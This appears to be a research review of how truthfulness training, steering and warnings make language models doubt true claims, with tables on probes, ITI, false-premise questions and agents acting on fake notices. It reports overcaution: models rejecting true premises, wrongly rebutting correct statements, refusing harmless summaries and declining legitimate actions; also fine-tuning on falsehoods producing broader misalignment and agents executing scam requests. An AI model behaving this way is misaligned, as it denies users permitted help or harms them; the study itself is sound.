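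On the natural pairs, pruning made no significant difference to any of the nine, and their average accuracy fell from 63% to 61%. Pruning therefore improved results on the reversed pairs with little loss on the natural ones. The classifier that used only the six features got every reversed pair wrong, as expected from how those pairs were built. It did better than chance on the natural pairs, so such features also carry some information about truth in ordinary answers, at least in those that Claude writes.

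These results are the closest the audits come to showing reversed errors. The worst-performing probes had learned from corrected myths to prefer a false claim to a surprising truth because of how the two were worded. But a choice between two answers tests only discrimination, so the results don't show whether the same probes would reject a surprising truth presented alone. They do fit the account in which a model learns to prefer negated answers.

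The reversed pairs also contain some strange sentences. The false answer about Napoleon's height begins "Nobody towered over Napoleon more than his own guards", a confusing way to say he was short. An automated check of 111 of the pairs flagged 40 in which restyling appeared to have changed what the false answer claimed. The researchers kept these pairs after confirming that the restyled answers were still false. Awkward writing may have lowered the scores, but every probe was tested on the same sentences, so it can't easily explain why training on the pruned set helped.

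### Whether a trained model would use the cues

Training a model to answer "no" can teach it to prefer "no", even when the answer is correct. "No" is often the right answer to a question about a myth, and someone who knows medicine will give it when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Namjoo and colleagues accept this defence of TruthfulQA, and they excluded yes-or-no questions from the natural pairs because the true answers would so often have been negative. Surprising questions with the answer "yes" would discourage a preference for "no". TruthfulQA has at least a few, such as whether more than 20% of Americans have passports.

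The passport question is also weak because it gives no date. Turner counted 19 such questions among the 256 he examined and thought the answers to about 15 could plausibly change. One is about which books are still banned in France. If France banned a book tomorrow, a model trained on the old answer would have learned to reject a true claim, even if the wording of its training data contained no misleading cues.

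TruthfulQA's makers have a different defence, that models probably don't exploit the tricks much when they answer without having seen examples from the test. That may be right, and Chandak and colleagues also caution that a model shown the question doesn't necessarily use the shortcuts that work without it. But anti-myth training usually supplies examples. In 2021 Lin and colleagues intended their test only for models that had seen none of its questions in training or in the prompt, and suspected that scores obtained with examples would overstate a model's truthfulness. Turner lists a score of 95.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro with 256 examples in its prompt, well above the best previous result of 80.8%. The examples can't have taught it many of the facts needed for other questions, but they may have made it more careful or taught it the tricks.

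The reversed pairs can't settle this for chat models. Namjoo and colleagues trained probes on fixed activations, but fine-tuning a chat model changes the model itself, usually using many other kinds of data as well. The probes also averaged only about 63% accuracy on ordinary factual answers, so cues in the wording could help them more than they would help a model that knows the answers. The risk is more direct when researchers use true and false answers to compute a steering direction, because a difference in style can become part of that direction. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends auditing the answers alone before using a dataset for steering. To test chat models directly, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on the full set and another on the pruned set, then ask both about surprising truths one at a time.

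## Experiments that train or steer models to be truthful

A brief search found no study in which a model was trained to reject popular misconceptions and then tested on surprising truths. Researchers have found several ways to make models more truthful, but they have mostly used ordinary factual questions to check for side effects. The closest evidence comes from a model trained to correct misinformation and then tested on questions that contained none.

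### Training a model to correct mistakes

*Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports on fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on examples whose reasoning always began by correcting a false statement. The model's accuracy on questions containing misinformation rose from 85.6% to 95.7%, close to the 98.0% it scored on questions without it. Telling the original model to make corrections raised its accuracy only to 88.2%.

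Because every training example included a correction, the model could have learned to treat every question as if it contained a mistake. But it lost only a little accuracy on questions without misinformation, so a model can learn to correct misinformation without treating everything it reads as mistaken. The loss could be larger on surprising truths, because questions about them resemble questions with misinformation more than ordinary questions do. A question about the Tuskegee study, for example, sounds like one about a conspiracy theory.

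A model can also learn about many mistakes without starting to make them. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of training models on students' misconceptions. A "student" model trained to make a particular mistake became worse at solving problems correctly. A "tutor" model learned the whole range of students' mistakes, and its accuracy stayed stable. Anti-myth training is more like the tutor's training, because it teaches the model to recognise errors rather than repeat them. But the study did not test whether the tutor mistook unusual correct solutions for errors.

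### How factuality fine-tuning works

Factuality fine-tuning aims at false statements of every kind, including ones that no human ever believed. In an early version, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, avoided the slow work of having people check each claim. An automatic judge scores several possible answers to the same question. It either checks them against an external source of knowledge or uses a large model's confidence in them. A training method called direct preference optimization then makes the model favour the more factual answer in each pair, by reducing

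loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

Here y₁ is the more factual answer and y₂ the less factual one. π is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave to that answer before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its original state. The loss falls when the probability of y₁ grows relative to that of y₂.

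The formula has no term for myths, so its effect on surprising truths depends on the judge. A judge that checks claims against an encyclopedia would support a true account of the Tuskegee study. A judge that relies on a model's confidence would favour familiar claims and might give a low score to a surprising truth the model had rarely seen. With either judge, an answer can leave out the surprising truth without saying anything false.

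Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, measured what happens when a model's fine-tuning data leaves out claims the model is unsure of. They split detailed answers written by people into single claims and estimated how uncertain the model Llama-3.1-8B was about each. Removing the most uncertain quarter before fine-tuning made the model's answers more truthful but less helpful. Adding a second set of training data, chosen for helpfulness, made the answers more helpful but less truthful. In one comparison, the helpfulness score rose from 22% to 35%, while the share of true claims in the biographies the model wrote fell from 57% to 51%.

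Wu and colleagues then tried keeping the uncertain claims and teaching the model to list them in a note at the end of its answer. This made no significant difference to how truthful or helpful the answers were, but the notes were almost useless for telling true claims from false ones. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of wrong claims flagged and the share of correct claims left unflagged) was between 50.5% and 54.7%, where guessing gives 50%. At best, the model flagged wrong claims about 9 percentage points more often than correct ones.

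This is the clearest measurement of needless hedging in these experiments. Wu and colleagues used biographies and obscure topics rather than popular beliefs or TruthfulQA. But the training would probably affect surprising truths in a similar way, because the model learned to express doubt about whatever it was unsure of, and the examples came from human-written answers that were presumably mostly true.

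### How inference-time intervention works

Unlike fine-tuning, steering leaves a model's stored weights alone. The best-known method for truthfulness is inference-time intervention (ITI), which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. It acts on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. There are 1,024 of them in the model Llama2-7B-Chat. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, describe the procedure in three steps:

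1. Run the model on questions paired with true and false answers. Train a probe on each head's activations to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and select the heads whose probes do best, typically 48 of them.
2. For each selected head, subtract the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones. The result is a steering vector, v = μ₊ − μ₋.
3. While the model writes, add a multiple of that vector to the head's activation, h′ = h + εv, where ε sets the strength.

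Zhan and colleagues compared ITI with their own method, REAL, which uses small neural networks instead of simple probes to choose the heads. They trained both methods on half of TruthfulQA's questions, holding some back to choose settings, and tested them on the other half. The language model GPT-5 mini graded the answers.

| Model | Method | Truthful | Informative | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
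| Llama2-7B-Chat | No steering | 33.3% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | ITI | 54.6% | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | REAL | 77.6% | 27.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No steering | 76.1% | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ITI | 57.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | REAL | 80.6% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

ITI helped Llama but made Qwen much less truthful. REAL improved both truthfulness and informativeness in both models, so its gains did not come from giving more empty answers. The heads it chose also helped on two other tests, one of linked facts and one of family relationships. The absolute scores look odd because at least 61% of the unsteered Llama model's answers must have been neither truthful nor informative, whereas Lin and colleagues counted an empty answer as truthful. The changes in the scores are therefore more meaningful than the scores themselves.

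The printed examples include one surprising truth, that the Sun looks white from space. Qwen stated it correctly without steering and with either method. When asked for the name of the villainous gremlin in the film *Gremlins*, the model replied "I have no comment" without steering, gave a wrong name with ITI, and gave a longer refusal with REAL. Zhan and colleagues count REAL's refusal as a success although the reference answer is Stripe, so they evidently consider it good to decline some questions that have known answers.

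The strength of steering matters too. On TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version, Llama2-7B-Chat scored 28.5% without steering. ITI raised this to 35.2% at a strength of 10 but lowered it to 21.9% at a strength of 30, about the same as random guessing.

### Why steering toward truth can backfire

ITI is based on the assumption that adding a vector that detects truthful answers will make a model produce them. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) steered individual attention heads in three models, using vectors for truthfulness and four other traits. They found many vectors that detected a trait but suppressed it when added, including some that separated examples with and without the trait very well. One vector in a Qwen model identified wealth-seeking answers with an AUC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model less wealth-seeking.

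To find these inverted vectors, Torop and colleagues checked how steering one head affected heads in later layers. They reversed a vector's sign if steering with it moved the later activations away from the trait. This improved ITI in 27 of 30 experiments. One exception was truthfulness in the Qwen model, where ordinary ITI raised the score from 0.83 to 0.91 and the version with reversed signs raised it only to 0.86.

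Inverted vectors could explain why ITI harmed the smaller Qwen model in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, who instead suspect a difference in how that model's attention heads share information. Neither group tested the other's explanation. Under either explanation, a developer would have to measure ITI's effect on each model.

Steering can also affect knowledge that has nothing to do with myths. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, studied a way of making models forget dangerous knowledge. It trains a model to shift its activations in a chosen direction on text about biology or cybersecurity, while keeping them unchanged on ordinary text. They used either a random vector or a truth vector derived from half of TruthfulQA as the direction. They then measured one-answer multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA, general knowledge on the MMLU test, and dangerous knowledge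 on the WMDP test.

| Model | Version | TruthfulQA | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 39.0% | 58.4% | 54.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | Random vector | 38.4% | 55.9% | 25.6% |
| Zephyr-7B | Truth vector | 44.9% | 54.9% | 28.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 28.2% | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Random vector | 28.6% | 53.6% | 25.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Truth vector | 34.1% | 53.0% | 25.0% |

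The training was meant to lower WMDP scores, and the random vector lowered them too, so the drop is not evidence that truthfulness destroys knowledge. The truth vector raised TruthfulQA scores by 5.9 points in both models. MMLU scores fell by 3.5 and 6.6 points, but most of that loss also occurred with the random vector, so the truth vector itself might account for a point or less.

### What a truth direction represents

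A simple calculation shows what steering could do to a model's judgement of a single claim. Suppose the model computes its support for a claim as a weighted sum of its activations, s = w·h. Adding a steering vector changes this to

s′ = w·(h + εv) = s + ε(w·v)

The extra term is the same for every claim, so it shifts truths and myths equally. Discrimination (d′) stays the same and only the criterion (c) changes. If w·v is positive, adding the vector makes the model accept more claims of every kind, and subtracting it makes the model reject more. Real models are more complicated because later layers can process the same added vector differently for different claims.

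In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed truth vectors from plain statements about subjects such as cities and chemical elements. Adding a truth vector to the activations of Llama models led them to label false statements as true, and subtracting it led them to label true statements as false. On the main Llama models, the effect was 61% to 92% of the largest possible shift. This shows that changing a model's activations can make it deny a truth without changing the facts stored in its weights. It doesn't show that anti-myth training has the same effect, because the researchers were trying to flip the answers.

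The same study found that the truth direction hardly changes between the end of pretraining and the finished chat model. A probe trained on the pretrained model classified statements in the finished model about as well as a probe trained on the finished model, with differences of less than four percentage points. This fits the idea that later training mostly changes which answers a model gives. However, the statements were about simple facts, and the finished models had gone through general training rather than training on myths.

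Models may not represent surprising truths along the same direction as plain ones. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But the probes did little better than chance when a model changed its answer to please a user, or when the user had asked it to make false statements. Training on all the kinds of data together produced a direction that worked for all of them. They conclude that models contain both general truth directions and narrow ones.

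The general direction was better for detecting falsehoods than for preventing them. Ying and colleagues steered a small Llama model on 1,024 factual questions from the SimpleQA Verified test, and compared the probability of each correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, the narrow directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5%, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The directions that helped made the wrong answer less likely and left the probability of the correct one unchanged, which is what a developer would want from anti-myth steering. They had almost no effect when the model initially favoured the wrong answer, so they would do little for a surprising truth that the model already doubted. The wrong answers came from other questions, so most were not popular misconceptions.

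A truth direction may also partly represent how expected a statement is. True statements are usually more probable than false ones in a chat model's output, so a probe can succeed by tracking probability. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated truth from probability. They gave a Llama model a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, followed by examples of wrong answers, which made the next false answer more likely than the true one. Six earlier probes then had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.79, while three others stayed near 1. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction that the false answer followed. All but one of the earlier probes ranked the false answers above the true ones.

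Such probes could plausibly fail on surprising truths. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a similar case by attributing true answers to personas such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. One probe's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when both the true and the false answers appeared under the same persona. But those truths were unexpected because of the persona in the prompt, and truths that are rare in a model's training text might affect the probes differently.

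The same study also suggests a remedy. The researchers trained a new probe on elementary facts and included questions where the prompt told the model to answer wrongly. True answers were then sometimes improbable and contrary to instructions, so neither probability nor obedience reliably indicated truth. The new probe's AUC was 0.98 in the persona test and 1.0 in the tests of probability and obedience. Anti-myth steering could similarly include surprising truths among its true examples, some of them without the negations common in TruthfulQA's correct answers.

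### When a "myth" in the training data is true

The experiments described so far used correct training labels. If a list of myths includes a true claim, a model trained on the list directly learns to doubt a truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a study of models that go along with users' mistakes, used a list of about 75 misconceptions from TruthfulQA, about 50 from a podcast, and more generated by GPT-4. One researcher checked the generated items using web search and GPT-4, but the paper warns that some statements on the list may be factual. Such a check is most likely to miss surprising truths, because they look like misconceptions.

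A few randomly wrong labels should do little harm to a steering vector. If a random share q of the pairs have their true and false answers swapped, the expected vector is (1 − q)v − qv = (1 − 2q)v, where v is the vector from correctly labelled pairs. With 10% of the labels wrong, the vector is a fifth shorter but points the same way, and stronger steering can compensate for the shorter length. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, similarly found that swapped labels had little effect on steering traits such as power-seeking until they made up 10% to 20% of the data. Replacing pairs with examples of one other behaviour did more damage, because it also changed the vector's direction. Wrongly labelled surprising truths have something in common, so they might change a truth vector's direction too, but Anderson and colleagues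 did not test truthfulness.

Fine-tuning a model on false answers can also change how it responds to unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The errors ranged from slight, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, to absurd, such as saying it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. They then used unrelated questions to test whether the model had become misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways its developers did not intend. When the training errors were in mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. The trained models stated false answers, but still gave the true ones more probability in multiple-choice questions.

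A second experiment more closely resembles training on a list of myths that includes a truth by mistake. The researchers chose 12 recent events for which the model strongly favoured the true outcome, and trained a separate copy to assert a false outcome for each. They used a probe to measure how strongly each copy still represented the true outcome as true. Copies that did so more strongly were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. When the training data described a coherent world in which the false outcome had happened, the model accepted the falsehood more fully and became less misaligned in 11 of the 12 cases.

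Suppose a training set wrongly listed the Tuskegee study as a myth. A model that represented the study as real might learn to deny it without changing that representation, and might become less honest on other subjects. A detailed, persuasive false debunking might damage the model's general behaviour less but its knowledge of the study more. Both predictions go beyond the evidence, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained each copy on answers that all asserted a falsehood, whereas a careless list of myths would contain a few errors among hundreds of correct entries.

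Their results also raise a question about training models on accurate corrections of myths. They point out that an update that contradicts a model's prior knowledge looks false to the model, whether or not it is true. If a model firmly represented a myth as true, training it on the correction might therefore affect it in the same way as training it on a falsehood. They did not train models on true corrections of this kind. The risk should be small where the model already represents the correction as true but still repeats the myth.

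### What these designs leave unmeasured

The steering experiments drew both their training and test questions from TruthfulQA, so a habit of rejecting popular beliefs would also have raised the scores. MMLU and SimpleQA Verified would detect a general loss of knowledge, but few of their questions sound like folklore, so a model could keep its scores on both and still dismiss the Tuskegee study as a myth.

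Multiple-choice scores barely change when the criterion shifts, and grading written answers for informativeness doesn't distinguish a sensible refusal from doubt about something well established. Wu and colleagues counted doubts about correct claims but didn't sort those claims by how surprising they were.

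## Experiments with false premises, warnings and debunking examples

A question can assume something false. Asking whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, for example, assumes that tigers lay eggs, and a good answer corrects this. By pairing such a question with a similar one whose premise is true, researchers can count how often a model objects to true premises as well as how often it misses false ones. Most of the experiments on TruthfulQA did not count both.

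### Training a model to object

*Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduced FalseQA, a set of 2,365 false-premise questions. Twenty people wrote the questions and then edited each one as little as possible to make its premise true. For example, a request to list software developed by Edison became one for software developed by Bill Gates. The small edits left few differences in wording that a model could use as a shortcut.

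Models of the time often had the knowledge needed to spot a false premise. GPT-3 answered that tiger eggs are larger than chicken eggs, but said no when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs. Hu and colleagues trained models to begin each answer with the label "tricky question" or "true question", then tested the models on 687 new question pairs and on ordinary science questions from another dataset, ARC-DA. In a second version, they mixed some ARC-DA questions into the training, a method called replay.

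| Model | False premises caught | Wrong objections to paired true premises | Wrong objections to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACAW-11B, before training | 8.7% | about 1% | 0% |
| MACAW-11B, trained on pairs | 88.8% | about 15% | 12.6% |
| MACAW-11B, trained with replay | 85.6% | about 12% | 1.4% |
| OPT-2.7B, before training | 5.0% | about 4% | 0.1% |
| OPT-2.7B, trained on pairs | 75.9% | about 25% | 33.2% |
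| OPT-2.7B, trained with replay | 76.8% | about 27% | 3.5% |

The third column is calculated from the reported accuracy. Half of the test questions have true premises, so accuracy is the average of the share of false premises caught and the share of true premises accepted.

Training made MACAW object to many more true premises, but it also made the model better at telling true premises from false ones. Its d′ rose from roughly 0.9 to 2.3, and its threshold, c, rose from about −1.8 to almost zero. The starting values are rough because they come from 100 pairs that the researchers read by hand. Half of the premises in the training data were true, and the ideal threshold for that mix under the base-rate formula is zero, close to where MACAW ended up.

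Replay nearly eliminated wrong objections to ordinary questions but made little difference on the paired questions. The models seem to have learned that ordinary science questions need no objection, without getting better at judging premises in questions that look tricky. This matters for surprising truths, which also look tricky. A developer who tested for side effects only with ordinary questions would wrongly conclude that replay had solved the problem.

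However, FalseQA's true premises are rarely surprising. One is that human blood is red. Its false premises are also simple, and *MultiHoax* (2025) reports that recent models handle such premises easily.

Hu and colleagues also tried prompting without training. With no examples in its prompt, a later version of GPT-3 labelled 98.5% of the false-premise questions as tricky. Its overall accuracy was only 53.2%, so it must have mislabelled about 92% of the true-premise questions as tricky too. With four pairs of examples in the prompt, it labelled 90.6% of the false-premise questions and about 39% of the true-premise questions as tricky. Showing a model truths alongside falsehoods can therefore considerably reduce how often it wrongly doubts true premises, while still letting it detect most false ones.

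### Rebuttals without matching truths

Chat models are trained on data from many sources, some of which rebut false claims but include no similar claims that are true. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined the effects in Tülu 3, a model whose training data is all public. About 250 training examples rebutted questions that credited an invention to the wrong person. The trained model also denied correct statements about who invented things. Removing these examples, or balancing them with examples that credited the right person, reduced the problem.

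Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that corrections of falsehoods can teach a model to deny truths. It also used a realistic number of examples for anti-myth training, since Joshi and colleagues got most of their improvement on TruthfulQA from fewer than 200 questions. But the truths that Tülu 3 denied were not especially surprising. The form of the question seems to have triggered the denials, which fits the accounts based on wording better than those based on folklore.

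Murray and colleagues also built an automated search for unwarranted rebuttals. It writes prompts, scores a model's replies, and writes more prompts like those that got the worst replies. The search ended by selecting 75 prompts for each model. Tülu 3 gave unwarranted rebuttals to 85% of its prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 to 52%, and Claude Opus 4.5 to 9%. We can't infer much about ordinary use from these figures because the search looks for failures. In one example, someone asked Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the right total, so it could evidently work out the answer.

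General chat training can also change how readily a model objects. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined FalseQA with questions about invented animals, foods and medicines. The base version of Mistral-7B declined 7.7% of the unanswerable questions and 6.2% of the answerable ones. The version trained to follow instructions declined 53.8% and 17.5%, so d′ rose from about 0.1 to 1.0 and c from about −1.5 to −0.4. Some of the extra refusals of answerable questions may have been sensible, if the model didn't know the answers.

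### Checking premises one at a time

Developers can also have a model check a question's premises without further training. The model lists the question's assumptions, judges whether each is true, and then answers or objects. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) compared this method with several others on four sets of questions. The methods that caught more false premises generally also objected to more true ones.

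Most of the errors came from judging the assumptions. In one question set, *Cancer-Myth* (2025), language models wrote patients' questions from 994 collected myths about cancer. Without outside evidence, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false assumptions, but it also rejected 67% of the true ones. Those figures give a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about 1.0, well past the neutral point toward rejection. When allowed to reason first, the model rejected 98% of the false assumptions and 78% of the true ones.

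Gemini did much better on assumptions about people, places and other entities from the database Wikidata, rejecting 92% of the false ones and 26% of the true ones. The smaller Llama-3-8B rejected 96% of the false assumptions and 77% of the true ones. Giving Llama four relevant passages reduced the share of true assumptions it rejected to 56%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject assumptions they cannot confirm. Such a model would probably reject a surprising truth that rarely appeared in its training data, but it would reject a dull, obscure fact for the same reason.

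They also estimated how much these errors matter in ordinary use. In a sample of 100 questions that people had asked chatbots, about 13 had false premises. They weighted each method's scores accordingly:

expected score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on true premises

Asking the question without mentioning false premises worked best by this measure. The sample is small, and people may make more false assumptions when they ask about medicine or law.

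Models also reject false premises more often when the premises are implausible. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) asked GPT-4o questions in German that falsely described politicians as taking part in a rival party's conference. GPT-4o rejected 94% of the premises that involved an unlikely activity, such as karaoke, but only 74% of those with a likely one, such as giving a speech. Every premise was false, so rejecting more of them could only improve the model's results. The model might also have doubted a true premise that a politician sang karaoke at a rival's conference.

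A model that rarely objects should make few reversed errors. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) found this pattern in the general on-device model that Apple makes available to app developers. The model confidently answered 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions as if the premise were true, but wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. This gives a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of about −1.5.

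The same model was much more cautious on a different task, refusing 18.4% of 310 harmless requests to summarise emails, news and similar texts. Three other models of comparable size refused none. A low refusal rate on one task therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. These refusals aren't evidence of reversed errors, though, because refusing to summarise an email is different from classifying its contents as false.

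Pandey and colleagues reduced the model's confident mistakes by sampling five answers to each question and withholding the answer when the five disagreed. Their percentages imply that, on 103 factual questions, wrong answers fell from 59 to 5 and correct answers fell from 44 to 24. The method therefore withheld about nine in ten wrong answers, but also almost half of the correct ones.

### Warnings before a judgement

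Warnings and debunking examples in a prompt can raise a model's threshold for accepting claims, improve its ability to tell true claims from false ones, or both. *Beyond Belief* measured the two effects separately. Three models rated the credibility of 500 texts from 1 to 7. Half restated guidance from public agencies. Other language models wrote the rest when asked for misleading stories about recent events.

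The models received an added message before some of the ratings. A forewarning said that false claims were circulating, while a scepticism prompt advised doubt more generally. Other messages combined the forewarning with examples, either from fact-checkers or from the generated stories. An automated judge had labelled those stories "accepted" if they seemed credible and likely to spread, and "rejected" if they did not. An unrelated message served as a control.

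| Message | AUC, Gemma-2-27B | AUC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUC, GPT-OSS-20B | Change in c, Gemma | Change in c, Llama | Change in c, GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.672 | 0.726 | | | |
| Forewarning | 0.816 | 0.713 | 0.750 | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.35 |
| Scepticism prompt | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.821 | 0.00 | −0.04 | +1.36 |
| Fact-checked examples | 0.827 | 0.675 | 0.707 | −0.02 | −0.28 | +0.04 |
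| Accepted generated examples | 0.683 | 0.674 | 0.759 | +0.12 | +0.31 | +0.38 |
| Rejected generated examples | 0.685 | 0.667 | 0.759 | +0.23 | +0.33 | +0.34 |
| Unrelated message | 0.679 | 0.671 | 0.710 | +0.14 | +0.28 | +0.37 |

On Llama, both kinds of generated example and the message unrelated to misinformation raised c by 0.28 to 0.33 and changed AUC by at most 0.005. The unrelated message had nearly the same effect as the examples, so the examples' content probably wasn't responsible. Llama's average ratings barely moved, though. With the unrelated message, its average for the agency guidance went from 5.64 to 5.69, and its average for the stories stayed at 5.25. The rise in c must therefore come from texts rated near the cutoff for acceptance, and a different cutoff might produce a different result.

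Some messages did improve discrimination. The forewarning raised AUC on all three models, though the gain on GPT-OSS was small. Fact-checked examples raised AUC from 0.755 to 0.827 on Gemma without making the model more sceptical, but did not help the other two models. The scepticism prompt worked best on GPT-OSS, where it also raised c by 1.36. Longer debunking messages, which included a refutation, made Llama rate the generated stories as slightly more credible.

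A higher AUC in these results means that a model got better at distinguishing generated stories from agency guidance, not truth from falsehood, because the generated "misinformation" was mostly true or unverifiable. Two people checked 150 of the accepted stories and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. They often disagreed about whether a story was true or unverifiable, but never about whether it was a problem.

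A model that succeeds by this measure could even have gone from believing false claims to doubting true ones. The scepticism prompt that gave GPT-OSS its highest AUC also lowered its average rating of the stories from 5.80 to 4.45, and most of those stories were probably true. Some doubt was reasonable, because the stories concerned events after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the average remained above the middle of the scale.

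### Warnings before an action

*Beyond Belief* also tested 196 deliberately false notices, each paired with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. After rating a notice, the model received a user's request to act on it and could use simulated tools to submit forms, make payments, send messages or add calendar events. In one version, a forewarning described urgent deadlines, account checks and fees as common in fraud, and told the model to verify such claims through an official channel before acting.

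| Model | Harmful actions, no warning | Harmful actions, forewarning | Legitimate actions, no warning | Legitimate actions, forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The warning prevented about three quarters of Gemini's harmful actions, but also almost half of its legitimate ones. Gemini's c rose from about −0.3 to 0.8, and its d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.4. Llama's d′ also fell, from about 1.1 to 0.7. The warning improved how well all five models' credibility ratings separated false notices from genuine ones, but the models got no better at choosing which notices to act on.

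The warning had little effect on the smaller Gemma and almost none on Qwen. Qwen still carried out nearly every harmful request, so its perfect score on legitimate requests isn't evidence that it handled the warning well.

A model can decline to act on a notice without judging it false. The warning told the models to verify notices first, but none of their tools let them do so, so Gemini may have declined because it was following instructions. The models also acted on many notices they distrusted. Among the false notices each rated 3 or lower, Gemini acted on 27% and Qwen on 99%. Asking for a rating was itself a kind of warning, and without that question harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average.

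Adding generated debunking examples to the warning did not improve on the plain forewarning for any model. A smaller experiment with 20 notices had a better result when it added a short invented example of a false notice, labelled with the techniques that made it misleading. This reduced the larger Gemma's harmful actions from 77% to 23% and its legitimate ones only from 98% to 90%, so d′ rose from about 1.3 to 2.0. On Llama, the same message reduced harmful actions from 52% to 32% and legitimate ones from 79% to 60%, leaving d′ almost unchanged. The example evidently improved Gemma's judgement but only made Llama more cautious.

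### Training on false and genuine notices

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama and the smaller Gemma on 249 false notices and 249 genuine counterparts. The models learned to carry out the request in each genuine notice, and to take no action on a false one and decline it with a fixed sentence. The researchers also trained a control version only on genuine notices. The test used 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checked claims and scam text messages, and 203 genuine requests. These results come from the version of the test where the model rated each notice first.

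| Model | Training | Harmful actions | Legitimate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 77.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine notices only | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False and genuine notices | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 86.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Genuine notices only | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | False and genuine notices | 15.5% | 83.9% |

Training on both kinds of notice raised d′ from about 1.2 to 2.4 for Llama and from about 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma. It also raised c, but only to about −0.6 for Llama and zero for Gemma. The side effects were small for Llama and larger for Gemma, which carried out legitimate requests about 15 percentage points less often than the control version.

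In the control version, which is roughly the opposite of training only on myths, the models saw only genuine notices and then acted on nearly everything. Training only on false notices might have made them refuse nearly everything, but the researchers did not try it.

Without the rating question, the trained Llama still carried out 70.9% of the attacks and the trained Gemma 43.8%, though both handled about 99% of genuine requests correctly. Llama's result varied widely between training runs. Adding a debunking prompt after training reduced harmful actions further, to 12.9% for Llama and 7.4% for Gemma, but legitimate actions fell to 76.0% and 71.6%. Combining two defences can therefore greatly reduce legitimate actions even when each alone reduces them only modestly.

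When the untrained Llama was given a debunking prompt on the same test, harmful actions fell from 77.5% to 56.4% and legitimate ones from 97.5% to 91.1%. The prompt made the model more cautious (c rose from about −1.4 to −0.8) but no better at telling attacks from genuine requests (d′ stayed at about 1.2), whereas training also improved that ability.

Prompting results are therefore a poor guide to whether training on similar material would do harm. They can show that a model's threshold for accepting a claim moves easily, sometimes even in response to irrelevant text. But a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, while training does, and it can teach the model new distinctions or shortcuts that remain when no warning is present.

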